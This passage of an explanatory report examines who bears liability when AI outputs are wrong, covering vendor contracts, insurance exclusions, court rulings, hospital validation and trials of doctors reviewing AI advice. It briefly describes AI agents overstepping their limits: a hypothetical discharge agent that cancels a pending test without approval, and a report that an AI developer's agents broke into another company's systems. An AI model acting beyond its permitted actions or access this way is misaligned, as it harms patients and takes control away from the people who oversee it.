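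If the customer has a valid claim despite the disclaimer, a liability cap limits how much it can recover. Anthropic sets the cap at the fees paid over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement had similar terms, with exceptions for matters such as gross negligence. The January 2026 version keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Individual subscribers can recover less. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes terms that limit Anthropic's total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid.

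Liability caps are also common in other software contracts. The contract company Common Paper finds that 99% of agreements for SaaS (software that customers rent over the internet) set the cap as a multiple of fees, and 96% set it at one times fees. Such a low cap is a problem for language models because customers can use a cheap subscription to inform decisions with far more money at stake.

An indemnity clause is a promise to pay the other party's losses from certain claims. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify business customers if a third party sues them over intellectual property, for instance because the model reproduced copyrighted text. Neither company indemnifies customers for wrong answers. OpenAI withdraws its protection for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features.

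Customers give indemnities too, and a safety rule in the usage policy can also determine who pays when it is broken. Suppose a hospital lets the assistant's advice reach patients without a qualified reviewer, and a patient sues Anthropic. The hospital has broken the usage policy, so under the commercial terms it must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment, unless an exclusion applies, such as Anthropic's own violation of the law. The liability cap does not limit this payment. OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 required an indemnity for claims related to "Customer Content", a term that seems to include the model's outputs. Read literally, this could make a customer pay for a claim about an answer that OpenAI's model got wrong. The AMA objects to vendor indemnities that make doctors pay.

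Audit rights rarely cover how often a model omits a pending test, which is what a hospital most needs to know. OpenAI's 2025 agreement, for example, let customers request an independent auditor's report once a year, but that report covered OpenAI's security. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists audit rights among the clauses becoming standard, but accuracy warranties and liability for hallucinations among those still in dispute.

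Customers get even weaker notice of model changes. The same OpenAI agreement required the company to notify customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do, and they then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that shortened the model's summaries might not count as a material reduction, yet it could cause the assistant to drop the pending culture from its list. Anthropic promises 30 days' notice of most changes to its terms, which are separate from changes to its models. All six services in *Terms of (Ab)Use* reserved the right to change without prior notice. Companies that build on a model can often choose a dated version, which helps until the developer retires it.

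Mack gives figures on how common some of these clauses are, from a sample of contracts held by the certification platform TermScout.

| Clause | AI vendors | SaaS generally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Indemnifies customers for intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
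| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often than other software companies, but they are less than half as likely to warrant that the product does what its documentation describes. The sample may not be representative, and the figures date from 2025 or earlier. They are also easy to misquote. *AI Vendor Contract Negotiation* (Sneider, 2026) reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability at a single month's fees, whereas Mack's figure covers caps of any size.

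A large customer can negotiate the terms of its contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends that contracts cover known limitations, required input data, testing, audit rights and material changes to the model. A hospital that negotiated all of these now would have much of what Article 13 of the AI Act is meant to give it. But a contract cannot change a party's status under the Act, so a hospital that is a deployer remains one whatever it agrees with the vendor.

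### A $2 million loss, by way of illustration

Suppose a manufacturer pays $100,000 a year for an assistant that reads its supply contracts. (The figures are invented.) A manager asks for every contract that will renew automatically this quarter. The assistant misses one, so the manufacturer must buy parts it no longer needs and loses $2 million.

The manufacturer asks the vendor to pay. The vendor answers that it never promised accurate output and that the contract made the customer responsible for checking. If that defence fails, the vendor can still argue that the loss was indirect. The manufacturer gets nothing if either argument succeeds. If both fail, the cap limits the manufacturer's recovery to $100,000, or 5% of its loss, and it bears the remaining $1.9 million itself. If it had been a customer for only three months and paid $25,000, the cap would have been $25,000.

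To cover the whole loss, the cap would have to be 20 times the annual fee. If one customer in a hundred suffered such a loss each year, full cover would cost the vendor an average of $20,000 per customer, a fifth of its revenue. At one in a thousand, the cost would be $2,000, which a small price increase would pay for. The vendor and the manufacturer probably don't know which rate is closer to the truth. Insurers specialize in pricing such risks, but so far many of them seem to prefer to avoid this one.

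### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they might cover AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers now want explicit limits. They sometimes add AI cover but more often exclude it.

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy forms for insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes generative AI from general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes it only from cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to cover for a company's products and completed work. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the exclusions' definition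 of generative AI, which covers any model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", so it would include an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

Neither running example fits these forms well. The manufacturer's loss is purely financial, which general liability insurance would not normally cover even without the forms. A patient with sepsis would normally claim against the hospital's malpractice insurance, which the forms do not amend. The forms matter more to a shop whose chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products.

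According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the insurer Berkley went further in 2025 by introducing an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and for errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. It excludes losses from using AI and from a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party used it. The solicitor in *Ayinde* who relied on his client's AI research would have been uninsured under such wording, even though he did not use AI himself.

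It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will charge extra for AI risk instead, because a policy that excludes something every business uses is hard to sell. Cyber and technology policies may also cover some AI losses, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026).

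Lam defends exclusions by arguing that insurers who cannot limit a new risk may refuse to cover the business at all, which is plausible. But an insurer that covers AI for a higher premium has a reason to ask whether anyone reviews the output, and could charge less if someone does. An insurer that excludes AI has no such reason, so wide exclusions would also remove one of the few private bodies that might check whether the output is reviewed.

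### Courts and the argument that users can check

A company's contracts do not bind outsiders harmed by an AI output, because those people never agreed to them. Courts have been unsympathetic to companies that expect outsiders to check the output.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812 because its website chatbot had misinformed him. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. This contradicted a page of the website that the chatbot linked to, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of its website against another.

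Schneier (2026) writes in *AI and Liability* that Air Canada called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but those words are the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to. The tribunal found the argument remarkable. Moffatt used the chatbot a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the case predates the current technology. Small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

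A regional court in Munich took a similar view of Google in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked a publishing house to subscription scams. German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant that becomes liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the court held Google directly liable because an overview contains new statements that appear in none of the pages it cites. Search engines had been treated leniently because the internet would be unusable without them, but the court did not think this was true of overviews.

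Google argued that users could check the results for themselves. The court rejected this, partly because an overview reads like a complete answer and carried no visible warning that it might be wrong. Another reason to reject it is that, even if every reader had a duty to check, the publisher would still be harmed by those who did not.

Vetrugno concludes that any company that uses a generative system to communicate with the public is now responsible for what the system says. He cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support this conclusion under different statutes. It may well become German law, but it is not settled yet. The Munich court granted only an interim injunction, and Security Management (2026) reports that Google will appeal. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

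The ruling also barely covers professionals. Doctors who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify everything under its terms, and they have the training to do so. A vendor could argue that the Munich court objected to making the public check the output without notice, whereas a hospital accepts that burden in writing. This argument is strong against the hospital but weaker against the patient, who never accepted the burden.

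*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, concerns a software vendor's liability for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that every employer rejected him. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional task of screening out candidates. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

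Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, so Sneider overstates the case in reading it as extending liability to both the vendor and the deployer. The theory still matters for oversight, because the less an employer reviews, the easier it is to argue that the vendor did the employer's job. This gives a vendor some reason to care whether its customers really check. A contract clause telling them to check may not protect the vendor from applicants' claims.

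### Deloitte's refund

In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte repaid the Australian government part of a fee of about A$440,000 without any court involvement. The employment department had paid Deloitte to review the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the department published the report that July, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a judge in the Robodebt litigation.

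Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing that the team had used an OpenAI language model, and refunded the last instalment. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Management consultants don't need a licence as lawyers do, so no professional body could discipline anyone for the citations the way a court or bar authority could have in *Farris*. The department could rely on its contract and its own reading of the report, but it published the report with the errors in it. An outsider who happened to know the literature did the checking. The refund was small compared with the fee, and even smaller compared with the cost of a wrong decision about welfare penalties, although nobody has shown that the errors led to one. A client that wanted more protection could have required Deloitte to disclose any use of AI before delivery and to confirm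 that a named person had opened every source.

### Agents that act without step-by-step approval

All these arrangements assume that a person reads an output and then decides what to do. An AI agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps towards it and often carries them out without asking. Reed and colleagues distinguish autonomy over goals, which the user keeps, from autonomy over solutions, which the agent has. They think the user's responsibility is unchanged when AI only presents information, even if users may gradually start approving everything. An agent that acts on its own weakens the assumption that someone in the organisation can foresee and control the risks.

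Approving an agent's final decision does not amount to reviewing the steps that led to it. Suppose the hospital replaces its discharge assistant with an agent, and a doctor tells it to prepare the patient in bed 12 to go home. The agent writes the discharge summary, books a follow-up visit, sends a prescription to the pharmacy and cancels outstanding tests because the patient is leaving. It then asks the doctor to approve the discharge. The doctor reviews that decision, as the usage policies require, but the blood culture is no longer on the list of pending tests because the agent cancelled it.

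The developers' terms make the customer responsible for overseeing agents. OpenAI makes users responsible for the actions of its personal agents, called dots, and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting limits and reviewing actions. Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow its policy, including when those agents act through browsers and connected systems. This is partly fair, because the customer chooses the agent's goal and access. It is less fair when the agent does something that neither the customer nor the developer expected, and the customer cannot inspect or retrain the model.

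Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between many health systems and the frontier laboratories over who will control agents and be responsible for them (Tanner, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, October 2026). Anderson said that in most US states the health-care provider is liable if a patient is harmed, whether or not it used AI. Hospitals are especially worried that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records. That fear is plausible, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

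This is one man's account, and he leads a group that includes health systems. It omits the laboratories' side, although their published terms make their starting position fairly clear. Control and liability are separate issues. A hospital might accept liability for an agent if it could restrict the agent's access, keep complete logs and approve every change to the model. A laboratory that insisted on keeping those powers would have a weaker case for leaving all the liability with the hospital.

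Schneier argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company cannot blame its software for a mistake it would have to answer for if an employee had made it. That is the right rule for the patient, who should not have to work out which company in the chain caused the error, but it does not settle how the hospital and the laboratory should divide the bill. Reed and colleagues note that an agent can be less predictable than an employee, and that an agent developed elsewhere may take risks its user would not. They would keep the user primarily responsible, but want regulation to recognise what each company in the chain contributed.

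Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) observes that contracts for agents are beginning to resemble those for outsourced services, with promised outcomes, broader indemnities and audit rights. A company that buys completed work can reasonably expect more from the seller than one that buys a writing tool. Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. He also said that Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance. He thinks more technology companies may buy it too, particularly where their products act with less supervision. But Doctronic sells a narrow service with a known use, so an insurer can estimate the cost of a bad prescription renewal. The developer of a general-purpose agent would have to find an insurer willing to cover almost anything a hospital might ask the agent to do.

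## Whether hospitals and professionals can catch the errors

Device law, the AI Act, professional codes and developers' contracts all leave much of the checking to the hospital that bought the product or the professional who reads its answer. This protects patients and clients only if those hospitals and professionals find the errors. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have surveyed hospitals about their testing and given doctors wrong advice to see how they respond.

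### What local validation takes

A hospital validates a tool locally by running it on its own patients and comparing the output with what happened to them. The vendor's results cannot replace this, because patients, laboratory systems and record-keeping differ between hospitals.

To test the discharge assistant, the hospital would collect past discharges, have clinicians establish which tests were pending in each, and give the assistant every chart as it stood on the morning the patient left. The last step is difficult because the records have changed since then. The blood culture now has a result, so an assistant reading the current record would have an easier task than the one it failed. The hospital needs someone who can reconstruct old charts, as well as clinicians with time to judge the answers.

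An audit also needs many cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) calculates that if a serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital must review roughly 1,000 cases to expect ten examples. It treats this as the minimum for detecting the harm; measuring the rate precisely would take more. If each case takes a clinician 15 minutes, the review takes 250 hours. The paper also calls for a new audit after every material change of version, so if a vendor made such a change each quarter, auditing that one tool would take 1,000 clinician-hours a year.

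### How many hospitals test

In a 2024 survey that provides the latest national figures for the US, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, which calculates risks such as readmission, inside their electronic records. Most of those hospitals said they tested it (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*).

| What hospitals with predictive AI evaluate | At least some models | All or most models |
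| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% |

These numbers are better than a sceptic might expect, and the share of hospitals that test all or most of their models was higher than in 2023. But the 51% of hospitals that responded reported the numbers themselves, and the numbers do not show how thorough the testing was. A hospital that checked a model once, on fifty patients, could presumably report that it had tested it.

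It is more worrying that 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it tested them for bias. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. Three-quarters of hospitals named several bodies as accountable for evaluation, and a quarter named four. This may mean that review is careful, or that each body assumes another is doing it.

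Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were also more likely to evaluate their models, according to the University of Minnesota's summary of a study of the 2023 survey. Chang and colleagues similarly find that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test theirs in 2024. The survey covers predictive tools, whose scores a hospital can compare with outcomes, and it is harder to evaluate a language model that writes a paragraph about each patient.

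### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital.

They measured its AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

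Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it, although billing practices differ between hospitals. It also dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way gets credit for recognising sepsis at about the time a doctor does, when the alert is of little use. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis. But its figures did not measure what a hospital needs to know, and a hospital would have had to understand the definitions to notice.

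Later tests gave widely varying results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools as a group did worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

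Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with an AUC between 82% and 92%. Outside validation probably helped bring about this improvement.

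Each hospital still has to choose its own alert setting for the new version. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases. Even at the right settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether a hospital evaluates it by patient or by score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 86% when it judged the model once per patient, but 62% when it judged every score separately. A nurse deciding whether to act on one alert may care more about the second figure.

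Two details in the paper by Wong and colleagues are discouraging for anyone who relies on downstream checks. The researchers wanted to test both versions silently, with no alerts reaching staff, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. And the prominent failed validation at Michigan did not make every customer switch. In August 2025, four years after that study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. Some of them may have good reasons, since it performed fairly well at one of the four sites.

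### How doctors respond to wrong advice

If the hospital misses a fault, the doctor may still catch it. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that the doctors could consult or ignore. Half the doctors saw the unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

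Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so the kind of training that AI literacy rules encourage did not stop the planted errors from lowering their scores.

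The trial was small, and its AI was wrong half the time, which should rule out any tool a hospital is considering. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. A separate simulation with 223 health professionals suggests that flawed advice can be worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that participants were much less accurate when given wrong recommendations than when they had no help.

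Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by AI errors. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct readings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These effects are large, but the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong far more often than a usable product would be.

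Showing sources is a common remedy, and US device law takes a similar approach when it exempts software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with citations. When the doctor had been right at first and the model was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to support it.

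The numbers are small and the citations were not randomly assigned, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may have been harder to spot even without them. Still, a doctor who reviews the basis for a recommendation can become more confident in a mistake.

Doctors also make some of the same mistakes as an AI assistant without seeing its suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% if not. The difference could be due to chance, and the assistant's vendor took part in the study. But the doctors who could not see the suggestion were not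 deferring to it, and they still often made the same error. A reviewer who is confused by the same cases as the model is a poor safeguard, even when working independently of it.

### How doctors respond to good advice

Professionals can also rely on AI too little, which gets less attention than relying on it too much. The Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has described a study of 227 radiologists who gained nothing on average from an AI system that outperformed most of them, because they gave its readings too little weight (*Third annual transplant AI symposium*).

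Clinicians in Kenya seem to have done something similar with real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which a language model had raised its most serious alert. The experts rated about 92% of the model's advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the experts judged their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since little of the advice was bad, most of those decisions were presumably failures to act on good advice.

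On average, though, doctors do better with a model than without one. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see a model's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they formed their own opinion first, and 85% when they saw the model's first. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's answers, the doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

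Harm can be rare when the model is good. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI for lung pathology in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of readings and rose in far more.

It is less clear that the doctor adds anything to the model on such tests. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews the main trials, finds that assisted doctors usually beat unaided ones but do not reliably beat the model working alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model alone scored highest, between 87% and 90%, although its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. Written cases favour the model because someone has already selected and written up the relevant facts. On a ward, the doctor can examine the patient or phone the laboratory.

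The results with real patients are more modest. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), which OpenAI employees co-wrote, compared 39,849 visits to Kenyan clinics and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when a language model checked clinicians' work. The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, with 9,691 patients, found better notes and treatment plans but no significant change in treatment failure within 14 days. Before adjustment, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, failure was estimated to be less likely with the model, but not by enough to rule out chance. With so few failures in either group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit.

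Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report on the patient with those of doctors who had not. It found no systematic difference and called this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. That seems too strong, because a doctor could copy one serious error a week without changing the general character of the notes.

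### Loss of skill

All these studies measure doctors who learned to work without the tool. A doctor who relies on the discharge assistant for years may get worse at finding pending tests, and a new doctor may never learn to find them.

Much of the literature on this is still opinion. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns, based on viewpoints and surveys, that trainees may accept a fluent answer too early and generate fewer diagnoses of their own. Some harder evidence comes from an older kind of AI, software that spots growths during colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced it. Experienced doctors working there without the software found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

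The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also concerns a visual skill, and skill at reading charts may decay at a different rate. But the study still gives hospitals a reason to measure repeatedly how well doctors catch errors, because a good result in the tool's first month may not hold in its third year.

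### Whether review lowers the error rate

Review can remove errors and it can add them. Let *e* be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part counts the model's errors that get past the reviewer, and the second counts the errors the reviewer introduces. The table applies the formula to two invented cases and to the dermatology study.

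| | Weaker model (invented) | Stronger model (invented) | Chanda and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outputs (*e*) | 4% | 1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong outputs caught (*c*) | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| Correct outputs overturned (*w*) | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Final error without review | 4% | 1% | 12.5% |
| Final error with review | 2.96% | 1.69% | 17.4% |

In the first case, 1,000 outputs contain 40 errors. The reviewer catches 20 of them and introduces errors into about 10 of the 960 correct outputs, leaving about 30 errors. In the second case, 10,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The reviewer catches 30 but introduces errors into 99 correct outputs, so the hospital ends up with 169 errors instead of the 100 it would have had without the reviewer.

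Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. A reviewer who overturns 1% of correct outputs has to catch more than 24% of the errors if the model is wrong 4% of the time, and more than 99% if it is wrong 1% of the time. So as models improve, a reviewer who performs as well as before can start to introduce more errors than they correct.

In the dermatology study's published counts, the model was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the doctors still reached the right answer in 31 of those. In the 644 decisions where the model was right, the doctors ended with a wrong answer in 67, mostly because they stuck to an initial mistake. Their final error rate was therefore 17.4%, which is higher than the model's 12.5% but much lower than the 29.2% the doctors had without it.

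When a lawyer looks up every citation to check that the case exists, *c* is close to 100% and *w* is close to zero. This kind of review is worthwhile however good the model gets.

The formula leaves out how serious the errors are. Suppose that in the second case the reviewer catches missed infections but causes unnecessary extra nights in hospital. If a missed infection does ten times as much harm, the 30 catches outweigh the 99 mistakes by about three to one, and a hospital could sensibly keep the reviewer even though the error rate goes up. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time and the value of reporting a caught error to the vendor, which may prevent many similar errors.

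It is also easy to misjudge *c*. Amoei and colleagues give an invented audit in which doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. The doctors therefore miss a fifth of the model's errors, about twice the 9.5% expected if the two erred independently, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. That share would be higher if some doctors deferred to the model's answer after seeing it. At the Kenyan clinics where reviewers counted harmful recommendations, clinicians kept only about 42% of them out of the final record.

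### The moral crumple zone

A hospital might also keep a reviewer who catches few errors because the reviewer can take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 essay. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

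One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Many accounts blamed them. Elish pointed out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and that they then had to take over when they most needed that skill.

The doctor in the discharge case only partly fits the description, because the doctor had no control over the assistant or the laboratory feed but could have opened the laboratory page. The partner in *Leiske* is a poor example of a crumple zone, because he chose the tool and could easily have checked the citations. The label fits best where a rule assigns someone a check they can't realistically do, such as noticing every omission in forty summaries before noon. Whether courts and juries blame that person is a separate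 question.

The policy scholar Ben Green made a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The promise of a human check also makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and it shifts the blame for failures from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

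Vague rules make errors harder to catch. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that writers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews the output, what evidence the reviewer uses, and what authority the reviewer has to overrule it.

Green's first point holds up well against the trials in medicine, although those trials also show that doctors often do better with a model than without it. That is a good reason to let doctors use a model, but a much weaker reason to skip testing it because a doctor will catch its mistakes.

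### Making review work

The obvious reply to Elish and Green is that most reviewers work under bad conditions and could catch the errors if they had better design, more time and real authority. Article 14 of the AI Act rests on this view.

Some experimental evidence now supports it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating three other language models gave the advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

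A warning light helps because it shows the reviewer where to look. The stronger model makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. Suppose a light flags 1,000 of those outputs, including 70 of the errors. The same mediocre reviewer now checks only the flagged outputs, catches 21 errors and wrongly changes about 9 correct answers. That leaves 88 errors, compared with 169 when the reviewer checked everything and 100 with no review. The reviewer also has ten times as long for each case and would probably catch more.

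But the 30 unflagged errors reach patients unchecked, and they may include the worst ones. A signal computed from incomplete data can't reveal what is missing from that data. In the version of the discharge case where the laboratory sends only final results, three more models reading the same chart would also report nothing pending, and the light would be green.

Another proposal, from Amoei and colleagues, is to make doctors commit to their own judgment before they see the model's, and to send disagreements to a second clinician who has seen neither answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first did no better overall than those who saw the model's answer first, and they did worse on final diagnoses and next steps. But the model was usually right, so the trial was a poor test of whether judging first helps doctors resist bad advice. The doctor's answer also influenced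 the model, so a hospital that wants two independent opinions has to hide the doctor's answer from the model too. When the model was given the doctor's answer first, it repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

More time would help some reviewers but is not enough by itself. The doctors in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had more than 12 minutes per case, slightly longer than the typical consultation in the Kenyan trial, and the planted errors still misled them. Authority also matters, because a doctor who may reject one answer but cannot get the laboratory feed repaired will face the same omission the next day.

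Hospitals could also measure their reviewers directly by planting errors in training charts, as the trials did, and counting how many errors the doctors catch and how many correct answers they reject. This would supply the evidence that Green asks for and show whether a new screen or a lighter workload had made any difference. It also takes far less work than measuring how much doctors' and models' errors overlap. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the doctors are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. At the error rates in their example, a model and doctors whose errors were independent would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. With 20,000 cases, they would pass in 60%, but at 15 minutes a case, that audit would take 5,000 hours.

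## How courts divide blame after a professional relied on AI

If neither the hospital nor the doctor catches the missing culture, the patient who developed sepsis can sue the doctor, the hospital or the vendor. Each claim needs different proof. In the US the doctor is usually the easiest to sue, while new EU rules make it easier to sue the vendor.

### What the patient has to prove

In a negligence claim against the doctor, the patient must prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. The duty is undisputed. To decide whether the doctor breached it, courts usually rely on expert witnesses to explain what a competent doctor in the same field would have done.

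English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. Quinn explains in *Adapting to the Future* that, since the 1997 case *Bolitho*, courts can also reject that opinion if it is illogical. A doctor who never opens the laboratory page could therefore still be found negligent, even if every other doctor on the ward does the same.

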